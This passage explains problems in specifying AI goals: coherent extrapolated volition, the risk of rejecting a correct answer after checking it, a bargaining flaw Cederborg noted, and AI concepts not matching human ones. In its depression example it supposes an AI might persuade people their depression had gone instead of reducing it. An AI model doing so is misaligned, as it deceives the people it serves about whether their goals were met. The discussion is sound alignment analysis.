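He suggests that if the ancient Greeks had built such a machine and given it their values directly, it would have pursued glorious deaths in battle. They could have allowed for being wrong by asking instead for what they would want if they knew more. But if they had looked at the answer before switching the machine on, they might have noticed that it contained hardly any glorious deaths and decided that the method was broken. Checking the answer can therefore prevent a disastrous error, but it can also lead people to reject an improvement.

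Another problem is how to combine the wishes of people who disagree. One possibility is a parliament in which idealized people bargain, and if they fail to agree, one of them, chosen at random, decides everything. Thomas Cederborg pointed out a flaw in this. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If bargaining fails, the others have a 99% chance of an outcome worth 1 and a 1% chance of an outcome worth −100:

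> 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is worse than getting nothing, so the 1% could demand control of the entire future in return for not creating hell. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough not to start from a random dictator. He adds that humans at their present level of intelligence probably shouldn't try to build coherent extrapolated volition anyway. Even before 2023, he did not recommend it as the goal of the first advanced AI, partly because phrases such as "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and value-laden.

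"Know more" also brings back de Blanc's problem, because the AI may not use human concepts. Suppose people want less depression in the world. Some psychologists think depression is a group of symptoms, such as poor sleep and low mood, that reinforce one another, rather than a single underlying condition. If the AI's model contains only the symptoms and the links between them, the AI has no quantity called "depression" to reduce. It might instead try to convince people that depression had gone, or fall back on their cruder concept and treat them less effectively than it could.

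People can sometimes deal with this without learning the better model. A patient who knows little about psychiatry may still have good reason to think that an experienced psychiatrist can judge how depressed he is better than he can. He might come to trust an AI in the same way, if its judgements predicted who would recover and who would relapse. But he could check those predictions only because he can recognize recovery, and he wouldn't know what to check if the AI's judgements were about a million copies of himself.
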